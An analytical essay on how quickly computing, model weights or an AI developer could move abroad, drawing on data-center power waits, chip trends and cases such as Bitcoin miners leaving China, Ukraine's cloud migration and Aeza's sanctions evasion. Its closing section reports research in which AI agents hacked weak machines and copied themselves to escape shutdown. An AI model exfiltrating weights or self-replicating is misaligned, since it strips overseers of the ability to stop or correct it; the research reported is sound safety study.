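For most builders, getting power takes longer than construction. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports that the shell of an American data center takes 18 to 24 months to build, but that the average wait for power is four years. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, a 100 MW connection takes seven years on average. Large transformers alone take two to four years to arrive from most manufacturers.

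These waits are longer than the two years or so in which some sites reached a gigawatt, partly because the two measurements start at different times. Lovely counts from the developer's first request to the electricity company, and Epoch AI counts from the first visible work on the land. A developer may have spent years in the queue before that work began. Epoch AI's sites are also the biggest and best-financed projects, whose owners can often pay for their own generators, as SpaceX did in Memphis with gas turbines.

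A company that decided today to leave its country would be closer to Lovely's starting point than to Epoch AI's. It would need somewhere with power already available, or a government willing to put it at the front of the queue.

Epoch AI's satellite record for Stargate UAE, a site that the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI, begins in June 2025. In Epoch's June 2026 forecast, the site reaches 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and 2 million by January 2028. On that schedule, it would take about two and a half years to go from empty desert to more capacity than OpenAI had worldwide at the end of 2025.

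Sites can miss forecasts like this. The same dataset included a forecast that Prometheus would reach 1 million H100-equivalents by October 2026, but Epoch AI's latest figure is 770,000. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, did reach 1 million roughly on time.

Once the building has power, the chips go in fairly quickly. Epoch AI notes that CoreWeave told investors in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and that by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. A haven with empty, powered buildings and a stock of chips could therefore have the chips running long before most legislatures could pass a law. But it would have had to spend billions of dollars in advance, without knowing whether anybody would come.

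### Is the hardware limit getting weaker?

The amount of hardware needed at the destination to run a model of a given ability is shrinking quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares Grok 4 with OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters but gets comparable results on several benchmarks. The smaller model has 32 billion parameters, which implies almost 3 trillion for Grok 4. At one byte per parameter, Grok 4 would need three H200 servers, or 24 chips, while the smaller model takes up 32 GB and fits on a single H100.

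With a model that size, the 50,000 free chips in the example could run 50,000 copies. The comparison holds only for those benchmarks, and a small model may do much worse on other tasks. But anyone satisfied with last year's abilities needs far fewer chips than developers needed last year.

Chips are also getting better at inference faster than their raw speed suggests. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing power. The larger figure comes from an index that also accounts for memory and the connections between chips.

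With a downloadable model, nothing needs to be moved. Anyone can download the 805 GB weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which fit on one H200 server with 323 GB to spare. If a government banned the model, operators in other countries could keep running the copies they already had, limited only by how many chips they could get. Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that open models like DeepSeek's were not far behind the best closed ones in quality.

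More countries are also getting large data centers, as the forecasts for Portugal and the UAE show. This gives a departing company more places to look for computing capacity, but no more chip suppliers, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. Huawei is unlikely to become a major alternative soon. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 without access to foreign memory chips.

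The largest AI companies are moving in the opposite direction, because their chip fleets are growing faster than the world's supply. OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, roughly quadrupling each year. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

The table below shows what would happen if both trends continued from the end of 2025, assuming the world total grows at the same rate as quarterly sales.

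| | End of 2025 | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| World total, H100-equivalents | 20 million | 50 million | 125 million |
| Share needed by a population that stays at 1 million | 5% | 2% | 0.8% |
| Share needed by a fleet that starts at 1.7 million and quadruples yearly | 8.5% | 14% | 22% |

A leading company's whole fleet gets harder to house every year, unlike a population that stays the same size, which gets easier. If the United States and China kept their combined 82% share of chips, the growing fleet would need more than all the chips in other countries by the end of the second year. Epoch AI doubts that the leading developers can keep growing faster than the industry for many years, because they would eventually be using most of the world's chips.

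Given these two trends, a company that left could probably find room abroad for an older or smaller model, and more room each year. It would have much more trouble finding room to run its newest model for all its customers, or to train the next one. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a cluster that could host a leading training run one year may be too small the next.

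Power is getting scarcer for these large fleets. Lovely reports that an American data center typically waited 12 to 18 months for power in 2022 and four years in 2026. By April 2026, large customers in Texas had asked the state's grid operator for about 410 GW. Many of those projects will never be built, but their requests still slow down the serious ones.

Small operations can avoid most of this. At Colossus 2's efficiency, 50,000 H100-equivalents need about 42 MW for the chips, which a company might find in part of an existing data center. Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. A country taking in either company's entire fleet would need to find about half as much power as New York City uses at its 11 GW peak.

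## What happened when computing had to leave a country in a hurry?

No leading AI developer has yet had to move its models abroad in a hurry, so most of the evidence comes from other kinds of computing. China drove out its Bitcoin miners in 2021. Ukraine copied its records to foreign data centers in 2022 while Russia was attacking. In 2025, a Russian company that rented servers to criminals tried to escape American sanctions, and in 2026, Iranian drones forced Amazon's cloud customers out of two Gulf states. In one AI case, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of training data because the chips they wanted were there.

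The quickest of these moves took about a day. Bitcoin mining, where the machines themselves had to go, needed about six months to recover.

### Bitcoin miners leave China

Bitcoin, a digital currency, relies on miners, who run the computers that keep its records. Miners compete to solve a puzzle by trial and error, and the winner earns new coins. Their combined speed is usually measured in exahashes per second (EH/s), where an exahash is a billion billion guesses. Most miners use machines that can do nothing else. These machines need a lot of cheap electricity, but they serve no customers, hold hardly any data and need only an ordinary internet connection.

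The Chinese government banned Bitcoin mining in June 2021. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that the network lost 38% of its computing power that month. That was roughly China's whole share, so Chinese miners seem to have switched off at about the same time. *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022) puts the low point at 57.47 EH/s on 27 June. By 21 December, 177 days later, the network had recovered to 193.64 EH/s, almost its earlier level.

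The low point probably exaggerates the loss. Researchers infer the network's speed from how often miners solve the puzzle, which depends partly on luck and can vary a lot from day to day.

Much of the new mining appeared in the United States, where it grew from 26.18 EH/s in June 2021 to 70.97 EH/s in January 2022. An efficient machine of the time, Bitmain's Antminer S19 Pro, made about 110 trillion guesses per second and drew 3,250 watts. The American increase would have taken about 400,000 of these machines and at least 1.3 GW of power. Miners found that power in seven months, while a large American data center now waits years for a connection. Miners can find power more easily because they can divide their machines among many small sites with spare electricity.

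The recovery is an imperfect measure of relocation, though, because miners around the world were also buying new machines and many of the Chinese machines never left China.

The Cambridge researchers estimate where mining happens from country totals supplied by four mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the winnings. A pool can normally tell which country a miner is in from the internet address of the miner's computer. But a miner who connects through a relay, such as a virtual private network (VPN), can appear to be somewhere else. Germany and Ireland together had 9% of reported mining in August 2021, although the researchers knew of little or no real mining in either. Miners in these four pools may also differ from other miners.

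In these data, Chinese mining fell to zero in July and August, then jumped to 30.47 EH/s in September. Nobody could easily have built that much hidden capacity in a month. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks it more likely that many miners had kept working behind foreign relays, then grew confident enough to use Chinese ones. (A nearby relay pays better, because a miner whose solution arrives late can lose the reward.)

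The centre's own figures support this. The United States had 42.74 EH/s in August, or 35.4% of the total, which implies a world total of about 120.7. The same calculation for China gives the total for September:

| Reported mining, EH/s | August 2021 | September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| World | 120.7 | 136.7 |
| China | 0 | 30.5 |
| All other countries | 120.7 | 106.2 |

Mining outside China apparently fell by 14.5 EH/s in a month when the network was growing and Kazakhstan was still adding machines. The simplest explanation is that some of the machines counted as foreign in August had been in China all along.

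China still had 21% of the world's mining in January 2022, second only to the United States. The hidden miners used small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity. The ban quickly pushed out a large part of the industry, but even a powerful state couldn't remove all the miners from its own territory.

Miners also had trouble in some of the places they moved to. Kazakhstan's share of mining rose from 8.2% in April 2021 to 18.1% in August, and its power supply couldn't keep up. Repeated outages late that year and a week-long internet shutdown in early 2022 forced miners to stop temporarily. The government raised taxes on mining and pursued unregistered miners. Kazakhstan had gone from taking miners in to regulating them in well under a year, mainly because their machines used too much electricity to ignore.

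### Ukraine copies its records abroad

Ukrainian law used to require that most government data, and some private data, stay on servers inside the country. As Russian troops gathered at the border, this rule became dangerous because an attack could destroy the only copy of a record. Parliament changed the law about a week before the invasion of 24 February 2022, according to Amazon's *Safeguarding Ukraine's data to preserve its present and build its future*. Most of the figures on what followed come from Amazon or its customers, who had reason to present the project favorably.

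On the day Russia invaded Ukraine, a manager from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, had lunch with Ukraine's ambassador in London. The Los Angeles Times' *Out of a war zone and into the cloud* (2022) describes how they used pen and paper to list the most essential records, including the population register and records of land ownership and tax payments. Amazon then flew rugged storage boxes, called Snowballs, from Dublin to Kraków, and they reached Ukraine less than three days after the lunch.

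By the fourth month of the war, Ukrainian organisations, including 42 government authorities, 24 universities and dozens of companies, had moved more than 10 petabytes (PB) of data to Amazon. Sending that much over a 10 Gbps link would take about three months of continuous transfer, which helps explain why the boxes were used. Nextgov's *How a push to the cloud helped a Ukrainian bank keep faith* (2023) gives a later total of 161 state registries and 15 PB of government data.

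The best timetable comes from PrivatBank, Ukraine's largest bank. Early in the war, Russian rockets hit within 200 metres of its data center, according to PrivatBank (2023). The central bank first let banks keep backups abroad, and on 8 March, 12 days after the invasion began, it let them run services there too. PrivatBank's chief operating officer, Mariusz Kaczmarek, told The National (2023) that the bank started moving on 10 March and finished in 43 days.

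PrivatBank announced that it had moved 3,500 servers, more than 270 critical applications and over 4 PB of data, and that a project of this size normally takes at least a year and a half. (The bank later put the data at more than 6 PB.) The physical servers stayed in Ukraine, and PrivatBank copied their software and data onto Amazon's machines. It had considered moving the hardware, but this would have interrupted its services for too long, according to an AWS case study.

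Customers lost access for less than 50 hours in total, mostly at night. The worst trouble came on the Saturday before Easter, when some customers couldn't pay for things. In DOU's *That was absolutely a world record*, Kaczmarek recalls that the bank switched to a new technical setup, had problems, switched again that evening and had problems with that one too.

Parts of PrivatBank couldn't move to the cloud. The bank had to rent physical equipment in a foreign data center for its connections to Visa, Mastercard and SWIFT. Its branches and cash machines had to stay near its customers, and staff still had to fill the machines with cash every day or two. The 43 days covered only the main data center. The second took another six months, and PrivatBank didn't finish the whole project until June 2023.

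Another Ukrainian banker, Hryhorii Tatsyi, told McKinsey that the decision to move came at 5 a.m. on the day of the invasion. Tatsyi's bank had moved a large part of its systems within three months, so PrivatBank was fast but not an extreme outlier.

PrivatBank's 4 PB of data is about 4,000 times the size of the trillion-parameter model's weights. At 10 Gbps, sending the data would take 37 days, compared with 13 minutes for the model. The bank also had hundreds of applications that depended on one another, and fewer than ten of its IT staff knew how to build on Amazon's systems. An AI company could move its model much more easily, but its customer accounts and payment systems might cause some of the same trouble.

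The state made all this easier. The central bank changed its rules in 12 days and PrivatBank took 43 days to move, so the legal change was, unusually, faster than the migration. The central bank's permission lasts until two years after martial law ends.

### Amazon's customers leave the Gulf

Unlike Ukraine, Amazon's customers in the Gulf had very little warning. Over the weekend of 28 February and 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that the strikes cut off power and that water used to fight the fires did further damage.

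Amazon groups its data centers into regions. Each region has at least three "availability zones" within 100 kilometres of one another, so that the others can take over if one fails. The strikes disabled two of the UAE's three zones at once, according to *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026). Customers who had followed good practice and spread their systems across zones could still lose everything. Amazon told them to move to other regions, such as those in Europe or the United States.

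Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company in Dubai, moved its computing to another country overnight, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*. Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE* (2026) reported that Careem was fully operational again by Tuesday 3 March. Careem has millions of users, so this is the best real example of a large online business moving its computing between countries in about a day. It stayed with the same cloud provider, which already had working data centers elsewhere.

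Other companies had a harder time. In the first days after the strikes, EnterpriseAM reported that Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app and contact center were still down. Amazon's main storage service was improving for new data but couldn't reliably retrieve data stored before the strikes. Customers without a copy elsewhere therefore couldn't count on moving their data, even if there were spare servers in Europe.

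Christian explains that government agencies, hospitals and financial institutions often have to keep their data in the country by law. Customers bound by these rules could either break the law or wait for Amazon to repair the damage.

Customers waiting for Amazon to restore service would have waited a long time. Bloomberg Law's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that Amazon at first expected a "prolonged" recovery. More strikes followed over the next few weeks, the last in early April. Amazon stopped billing customers in the UAE region and said that restoring normal operations would take several months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*.

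On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, Amazon said it couldn't restore the resources and data that existed only in one of the UAE zones, Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. The Bahrain region was effectively offline. Customers who had kept their only copy there permanently lost their data, Markovic (2026) confirms in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*. Amazon gave no date for reopening.

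The UAE is considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Christian suggests that governments may also have to let companies keep backups abroad. Ukraine had begun allowing this just before it needed to.

An AI developer in Careem's position would have had more trouble finding machines. Careem needed ordinary servers, which Amazon has in 39 regions, but the developer would have needed accelerators, which were scarce in early 2026. Its weights would have survived if it had a copy abroad, but many of its users might have had to wait until it found enough accelerators.

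### Chinese engineers carry data to Malaysia

In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. Huang and Lin (2025) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* that the drives held 80 TB of spreadsheets, images and video for training an AI model. The engineers' employer, which the article doesn't name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center because American export controls made such chips hard to get in China.

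(Some later accounts multiplied 80 TB by the number of drives and arrived at 4.8 PB. The *Journal*'s wording implies 80 TB in total, or about 1.3 TB per drive, which is an ordinary size.)

The engineers chose suitcases because they thought sending the data over the internet could take months. Sending 80 TB takes about a week at 1 Gbps and 74 days at 100 Mbps, so their estimate implies a slow connection. A direct flight from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur takes a little over six hours, so the suitcases were much faster than either connection.

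Preparation took far longer than the flight. The company's engineers spent more than eight weeks refining the data and adjusting the training program, because they knew big changes would be hard to make once the data had left China. By the time the article appeared in mid-June, the team had returned with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters. So the whole project took about five months, most of it preparation and training.

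The company also had to use a different legal entity. In July 2024, it had used the same data center through a Singaporean subsidiary. Then Nvidia and its vendors began checking more strictly who was using the chips, and the data center asked the company to work through a Malaysian firm instead. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. The engineers were careful at customs too, spreading the drives over four suitcases in 2025 after carrying them all in one piece of luggage in 2024.

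The chips and servers stayed where they were because bringing them into China would have been smuggling, and authorities in the region were getting stricter about it. In February 2025 Singapore accused three people of lying about where Nvidia servers would end up, although it said it had no legal duty to enforce other countries' export controls.

Renting was harder for governments to deal with. In May 2025, the United States had issued guidance warning American companies to stop customers from using their chips to train Chinese models. After the article appeared, Malaysia said it was verifying the reports, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). The American rule on remote access came in November 2026, about 20 months after the flight. At eight chips per server, 300 servers would hold about 2,400 chips. If they were H100s, that would be around three times the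 threshold at which a data center now needs a licence.

The story relies on unnamed people and one company. But it's the only case here where someone trained an AI model abroad to get around a government's restrictions. Doing so took months of planning for a few thousand chips at most.

### Aeza changes its name on the network

Aeza Group, based in St Petersburg, provided "bulletproof hosting", renting servers to criminals and shielding them from the authorities. Its customers included operators of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) and a Russian drug market. On 1 July 2025 the United States sanctioned the group, several affiliated companies and four of its leaders, freezing any American assets they had and barring Americans from doing business with them (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology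 Theft*).

Aeza reacted within a day. Recorded Future's *Malicious Infrastructure Finds Stability with aurologic GmbH* traces its first steps through public internet records, and other security companies followed the later ones:

| Date | Aeza's move | Governments' move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | | US sanctions Aeza |
| Within 24 hours | Starts assigning its US addresses to a Serbian company, only hours old | |
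| 3–4 July | A British company, Hypercore, appears and receives a block of addresses | |
| 10 July | Hypercore gets its own network number | |
| 20 July | More addresses start moving to Hypercore's network | |
| 19 September | | UK sanctions Aeza's British company |
| 19 November | | US sanctions Hypercore, the Serbian company, an Uzbek company and two individuals |

Silent Push, a security company, detected the shift on 20 July and counted more than 2,100 addresses on Hypercore's new network. The evidence points to something much smaller than a whole hosting business moving in under three weeks, though the count gives that impression.

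Registries record which organisation holds each block of internet addresses, and network operators announce to one another which blocks they can reach. The addresses aren't tied to a particular machine or building. If Aeza changes the name in the registry and has Hypercore announce the block, the servers can stay in the same racks while anyone who looks up their addresses sees a different company.

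Three pieces of evidence suggest this is mostly what happened. A year before the sanctions, Qurium (2024), a digital rights group, had located Aeza's equipment in Moscow and in two data centers in Frankfurt. Months after the sanctions, about half the address blocks of Aeza's British company still reached the internet through aurologic, a German provider it had used since 2024. Records from Hurricane Electric, a network operator, list only two networks connected to Hypercore's, both of them Aeza's, so as far as they show, Hypercore's traffic had to pass through Aeza, the company it was supposed to have replaced.

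Aeza could still have moved some servers unnoticed, because routing records show which networks carry the traffic, not where each machine is. But another hosting company under sanctions, Stark Industries, followed a similar pattern. GreyNoise found that Stark's legal names and branding changed while the underlying network stayed the same.

Aeza could replace its name more easily than its connection to the internet. In August 2024, after Qurium exposed Aeza's role in a Russian disinformation campaign, Aeza revealed that a British provider had ended its contract. Aeza kept operating by turning to aurologic. After the American sanctions, aurologic's chief executive argued that Aeza Group was not its contractual customer and that aurologic complied with German law.

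The United States imposed its second round of sanctions 141 days after the first. The Treasury's statement, *United States, Australia, and United Kingdom Sanction Russian Cybercrime Infrastructure Supporting Ransomware*, says that Aeza had used Hypercore to move its addresses and evade the sanctions. It also names Aeza's new director and a man who helped set up the new companies and payment methods. On the same day, the UK government sanctioned Aeza Group itself.

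All 141 days were execution time, because the United States already had the legal power and only had to apply it to new names. Aeza started its response in one day. A government that lists companies one at a time will be far too slow to keep up, although the American action was still much quicker than the tax negotiations. Hypercore's network disappeared from global routing on 27 February 2026, 100 days after the American sanctions. The sanctions may have caused this, or Aeza may have moved on to another name.

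### How far do these cases resemble AI?

The table uses PrivatBank to represent Ukraine and Careem to represent the Gulf, because their moves have the clearest dates.

| Case | Data | Legal identity | Machines | Time | Resemblance to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin miners | Hardly any to move | Not the main obstacle | Many went abroad, others hid in China | About 6 months for the network to recover | Strong for chips and power, weak for networks and customers |
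| PrivatBank | Over 4 PB copied abroad | Stayed Ukrainian | Stayed in Ukraine | 43 days for the main data center | Moderate: a large live service, but with far more data and software than a model |
| Careem | Service restored from other regions | Stayed in Dubai | Stayed in the Gulf | About a day | Strong for a prepared company, if accelerators are free |
| Chinese AI developer | 80 TB out, several hundred GB back | New Malaysian company | Stayed in Malaysia | More than 8 weeks to prepare, up to about 3 months abroad | It is AI, but only one training project |
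| Aeza | Little sign of a move | New companies in several countries | Probably stayed | 1 to 20 days | Strong for hiding who is in charge, weak for finding capacity |

Bitcoin mining is the closest match for a company that has to take its chips with it, but it probably makes the move look too easy. A miner can plug in one machine at a time and start earning at once. Accelerators for a large model have to work together over very fast connections, and a company with customers can't shut down for months and then resume where it left off. Hidden mining is also a poor guide to hidden AI at large scale, because thousands of small sites can mine without communicating with one another, while a big training run can't yet be split up that way. Small sites could still run inference on smaller models.

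The cloud cases more closely resemble that of a company that leaves its chips behind and rents others. Careem moved in a single night, which fits the estimate that a prepared company could start a model abroad in minutes or hours. PrivatBank took 43 days, which suggests that everything around the model may take longer. Both companies could use ordinary servers from a provider that wanted to help them.

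PrivatBank, Careem and the Chinese miners also had no government trying to hold them back. Ukraine changed its law so that PrivatBank could leave, and the UAE had no dispute with Careem. China wanted mining to stop and had little reason to keep the machines. Only Aeza and the Chinese AI developer faced a government that wanted to stop them, and neither had to move a large stock of machines across a border. Nobody in these five cases tried to flee their own government with a large stock of machines, as an AI company taking its accelerators would.

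## Who could move an AI abroad, and what could stop them?

An AI's developer could move it abroad, someone else with the weights could run it in another country, or the AI could copy itself there without permission. A law that stops a developer with thousands of staff may not stop a thief who can carry the weights on a disk drive.

### The developer

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the US president could easily stop a leading developer from leaving and probably would. The developer it has in mind wants to be completely out of Washington's reach, so it can't keep renting from American cloud companies. Such a developer would face these obstacles:

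1. **Chips.** Shipping AI chips out of the country counts as an export even if nobody sells them. The president can tighten export rules without asking Congress.
2. **Money.** The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest, if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad.
3. **Helpers.** Cloud providers, banks, shipping companies and advisers would risk prosecution if they took part.
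4. **Secrecy.** Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to coordinate the move, so the government would find out.

The developer could abandon its American assets and start again abroad, but the US government could then threaten to cut off chip manufacturers' access to American equipment and software if they filled the developer's orders. Developers have threatened to leave before to avoid regulation, but Redwood Research concludes that such threats aren't credible.

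The argument about chips is the strongest. Smugglers often move a few thousand at a time, while a leading developer would need millions. Epoch AI's central estimate is that all the chips smuggled into China through 2025 came to well under half of what OpenAI was using. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent most of their chips, so they have few of their own to ship.

IEEPA is a little less certain to apply, because it requires a threat from abroad and this would be a dispute between an American company and its own government. Redwood Research expects powerful AI outside American control to qualify, since the government has interpreted that requirement broadly. Courts ruled against the tariffs that President Trump imposed under the act, but Redwood Research argues that those were taxes, while this would be an outright restriction. Even if the developer eventually won in court, it might be unable to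 pay its staff for months.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic supports the point about helpers. Masnick (2026), of the technology site Techdirt, reports that a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) triggered the order and that Amazon had tipped off the government. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and rents the company much of its computing power. A developer planning to move abroad would have to hide this from such companies or trust them to keep quiet.

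The argument has a gap because one employee can secretly copy a model's weights, even though a company can't secretly move thousands of people. Redwood Research answers that a highly capable model appearing abroad without a long training run would look suspicious. That's true, but officials would be alerted only after the weights had left, and only if somebody let outsiders use the model.

### Do these powers cover a file?

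Redwood Research lists model weights among the things the president could block under IEEPA, but doesn't discuss the act's exception for "information or informational materials". The president can't use IEEPA to stop exports of these materials, whatever their format. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok. A developer could argue that the exception also covers model weights.

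The exception doesn't protect material that export law controls for certain security reasons, such as preventing the spread of weapons. The government would therefore be in a stronger legal position if it used export law from the start.

The US government's AI Diffusion Rule would have imposed the first export controls on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls*, but the government never enforced the rule and has since dropped it. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* explains that the rule exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models less powerful than the best open ones. The rule also set security conditions for storing the most advanced American weights abroad.

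BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* warned that helping certain foreign companies train an advanced model created a substantial risk of an illegal export because the weights' "digital nature" made them easy to move.

Even without that rule, officials can restrict a particular model, as they did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That order concerned foreigners' access, and Anthropic complied without a court challenge, so it doesn't settle whether courts would uphold a ban on copying weights to a company's own servers abroad. A developer might also claim that the weights are protected speech. In a 2000 case about encryption exports, a US appeals court accepted this argument for source code. But programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and people can't read a model's trillion weights that way.

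The government would probably win such a case if it acted under export law and gave a plausible security reason, but winning wouldn't bring the weights back. Sending them abroad can take only minutes, so a ban works mainly by making people afraid to try. Violating US export law can carry up to 20 years in prison, which should deter an executive who wants to stay in the US. An employee who has already left for good has less to fear, at least in countries that won't extradite.

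### A slow departure

A developer might have more success by leaving gradually. It could build each new data center abroad, keep up-to-date weights there and hire more of its staff locally. Redwood Research thinks this would also provoke the government, and that the company would still struggle to stop relying on American banks and cloud providers.

The second point is more convincing than the first. A sudden departure would be major news, but new data centers abroad look like ordinary business. American officials have supported some of them, including the site in the United Arab Emirates that is due to supply OpenAI. The Biden administration would have required companies to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, but that rule is gone. Redwood Research says it found no good estimates of where each developer's computing power is, so outsiders might have trouble noticing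 a gradual shift.

Suppose a developer has 30% of its computing power abroad when it breaks with Washington, and the host country lets it keep using the chips. It loses 70% of its capacity at once, but it doesn't have to look for spare chips or send any weights. Its trouble comes later, when it can't buy new chips. If a rival of the same original size quadruples its fleet every year, as OpenAI has been doing, the developer's relative position changes quickly:

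| Time since the break | Developer's capacity | Rival's capacity | Developer's share of rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| One year | 30 | 400 | 7.5% |
| Two years | 30 | 1,600 | Under 2% |

The developer could still run its existing models for years, and improve them as far as 30% of its old capacity allowed. It would fall behind on new ones unless it found a much more efficient way to train them. A slow departure therefore makes it easier to escape restrictions on a model that already exists than to stay among the leaders. (A government worried about that particular model might not find this reassuring.)

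### What if the government doesn't object?

All these powers are optional, so Redwood Research's conclusion depends on the president wanting to use them. Redwood has decent evidence for this. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House called American dominance in AI a "national security imperative". The Biden administration took a similar view, and most of the public supports limits on exporting powerful models.

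Still, a company is most likely to want to leave when it is on bad terms with the government, and some officials may then be glad to see it go. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports on an October 2026 filing in which Anthropic warned the US securities regulator that it could face selective investigations, licensing restrictions and visa problems because of its political engagement. The government had approved H-1B visas, for specialised foreign workers, for 219 people at the company since fiscal year 2021. These visas give the government leverage over Anthropic, but cancelling them would push some of its experts abroad, where the company would need them if it relocated.

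Support for restrictions can also fade quickly. By 29 June 2026 the White House faced growing criticism over its limits on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models (Combs, 2026, *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire*). It lifted the controls on Anthropic the next day, 18 days after imposing them.

If the US government allowed a developer to move its AI abroad, American cloud companies could help, and the main delay would be finding or building computing capacity there. The developer would still rely on American chips, and a later president could stop it from buying more. It would need either several administrations in a row that didn't interfere or another source of chips to become independent.

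### Customers and thieves

Most customers of a closed model don't have its weights. They send requests to the developer's servers, so the developer can cut them off, as Anthropic did in June. Companies that download an open model, or run a closed one on their own machines under a licence, can keep using it after the developer or a government tells them to stop, and so can anyone who steals the weights.

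Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* why nobody can reliably recall a model's weights. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development, and asks what could make a halt impossible. One problem is that training already produces many copies, because developers hold the weights on many chips and save numerous checkpoints. Even if a developer complied with a government's order to delete a model, other governments would have no way to check that every copy was gone.

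Sharing the weights with only a few trusted people offers limited protection. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop a small group from passing them on, but would find it very hard to verify that they had. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, and within about two weeks somebody had posted them for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but people had already made copies.

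Governments therefore have their best chance before the first copy gets out. Barnett estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, while a few are enough to run it. Officials can watch the few sites big enough for training, but to stop people from running a stolen model, they would have to watch every small cluster.

The thief has a different problem, which is getting enough chips to do much with the model. One copy of a trillion-parameter model needs about eight H200s. At the early December rental price of $6.53 per chip per hour, that comes to about $460,000 a year:

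| Copies | H200s needed | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | $460,000 |
| 100 | 800 | $46 million |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | $460 million |

Many criminal groups and almost any government could pay to run one copy. A thief who wants to run a thousand needs a large supplier that won't ask many questions about the work. If the thief were a Chinese company, a data center would need an American licence to serve it, because the 8,000 H200s required are more than ten times the licensing threshold.

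Selling access to a stolen model would help pay for the computing it needs, but it would also show people what the model can do. The developer might recognise it, which would give the seller's bank and cloud provider a reason to drop the seller. A thief who uses the model quietly avoids this risk but has to cover the whole computing cost. Either way, the model will fall behind newer ones unless the thief trains it further or steals the next version.

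An intelligence agency that stole a model would have fewer of these worries because it doesn't need customers and may have its own data centers. If it ran the model there, no outside supplier could shut it down, though the agency's stock of chips would still limit how many copies it could run.

### An AI that copies itself

An AI that copies itself without permission wouldn't need a country that welcomes it. Countries compete to attract companies because companies bring jobs and tax revenue, but few would want an uncontrolled AI on their machines. The AI would have to rely on computer owners who didn't notice it or on people willing to help.

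In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct kind of threat, though models couldn't yet do everything this would require. Researchers then began to measure the necessary abilities separately. In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on obtaining resources, getting model weights out, setting up copies on other machines and keeping those copies running. They found no credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many of the individual tasks.

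By May 2026, several models could break into a vulnerable computer in tests and install a working copy of a model there without human help. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports these experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety group. In some runs, the copy then did the same to another computer. Newer models succeeded much more often than those from a year earlier.

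Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) reports that researchers' biggest worry is that shutting down one infected computer wouldn't be enough if the AI had already copied itself elsewhere.

However, the conditions were very favourable. The researchers told the models to copy themselves and pointed them to deliberately weak targets without the defences a real company would normally have. Only the open models copied their own weights. The closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI had no access to theirs, so they installed an open model instead. To escape, a closed model would first have to get its weights out of the developer's systems.

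In Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who wasn't involved in the research, compares the test environments to "soft jelly" and argues that sending 100 GB across a company's network for every new copy would attract attention. This objection is weaker at AI companies, where such transfers are routine. But few computers on the internet have suitable chips, and Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding ones that are both reachable and vulnerable.

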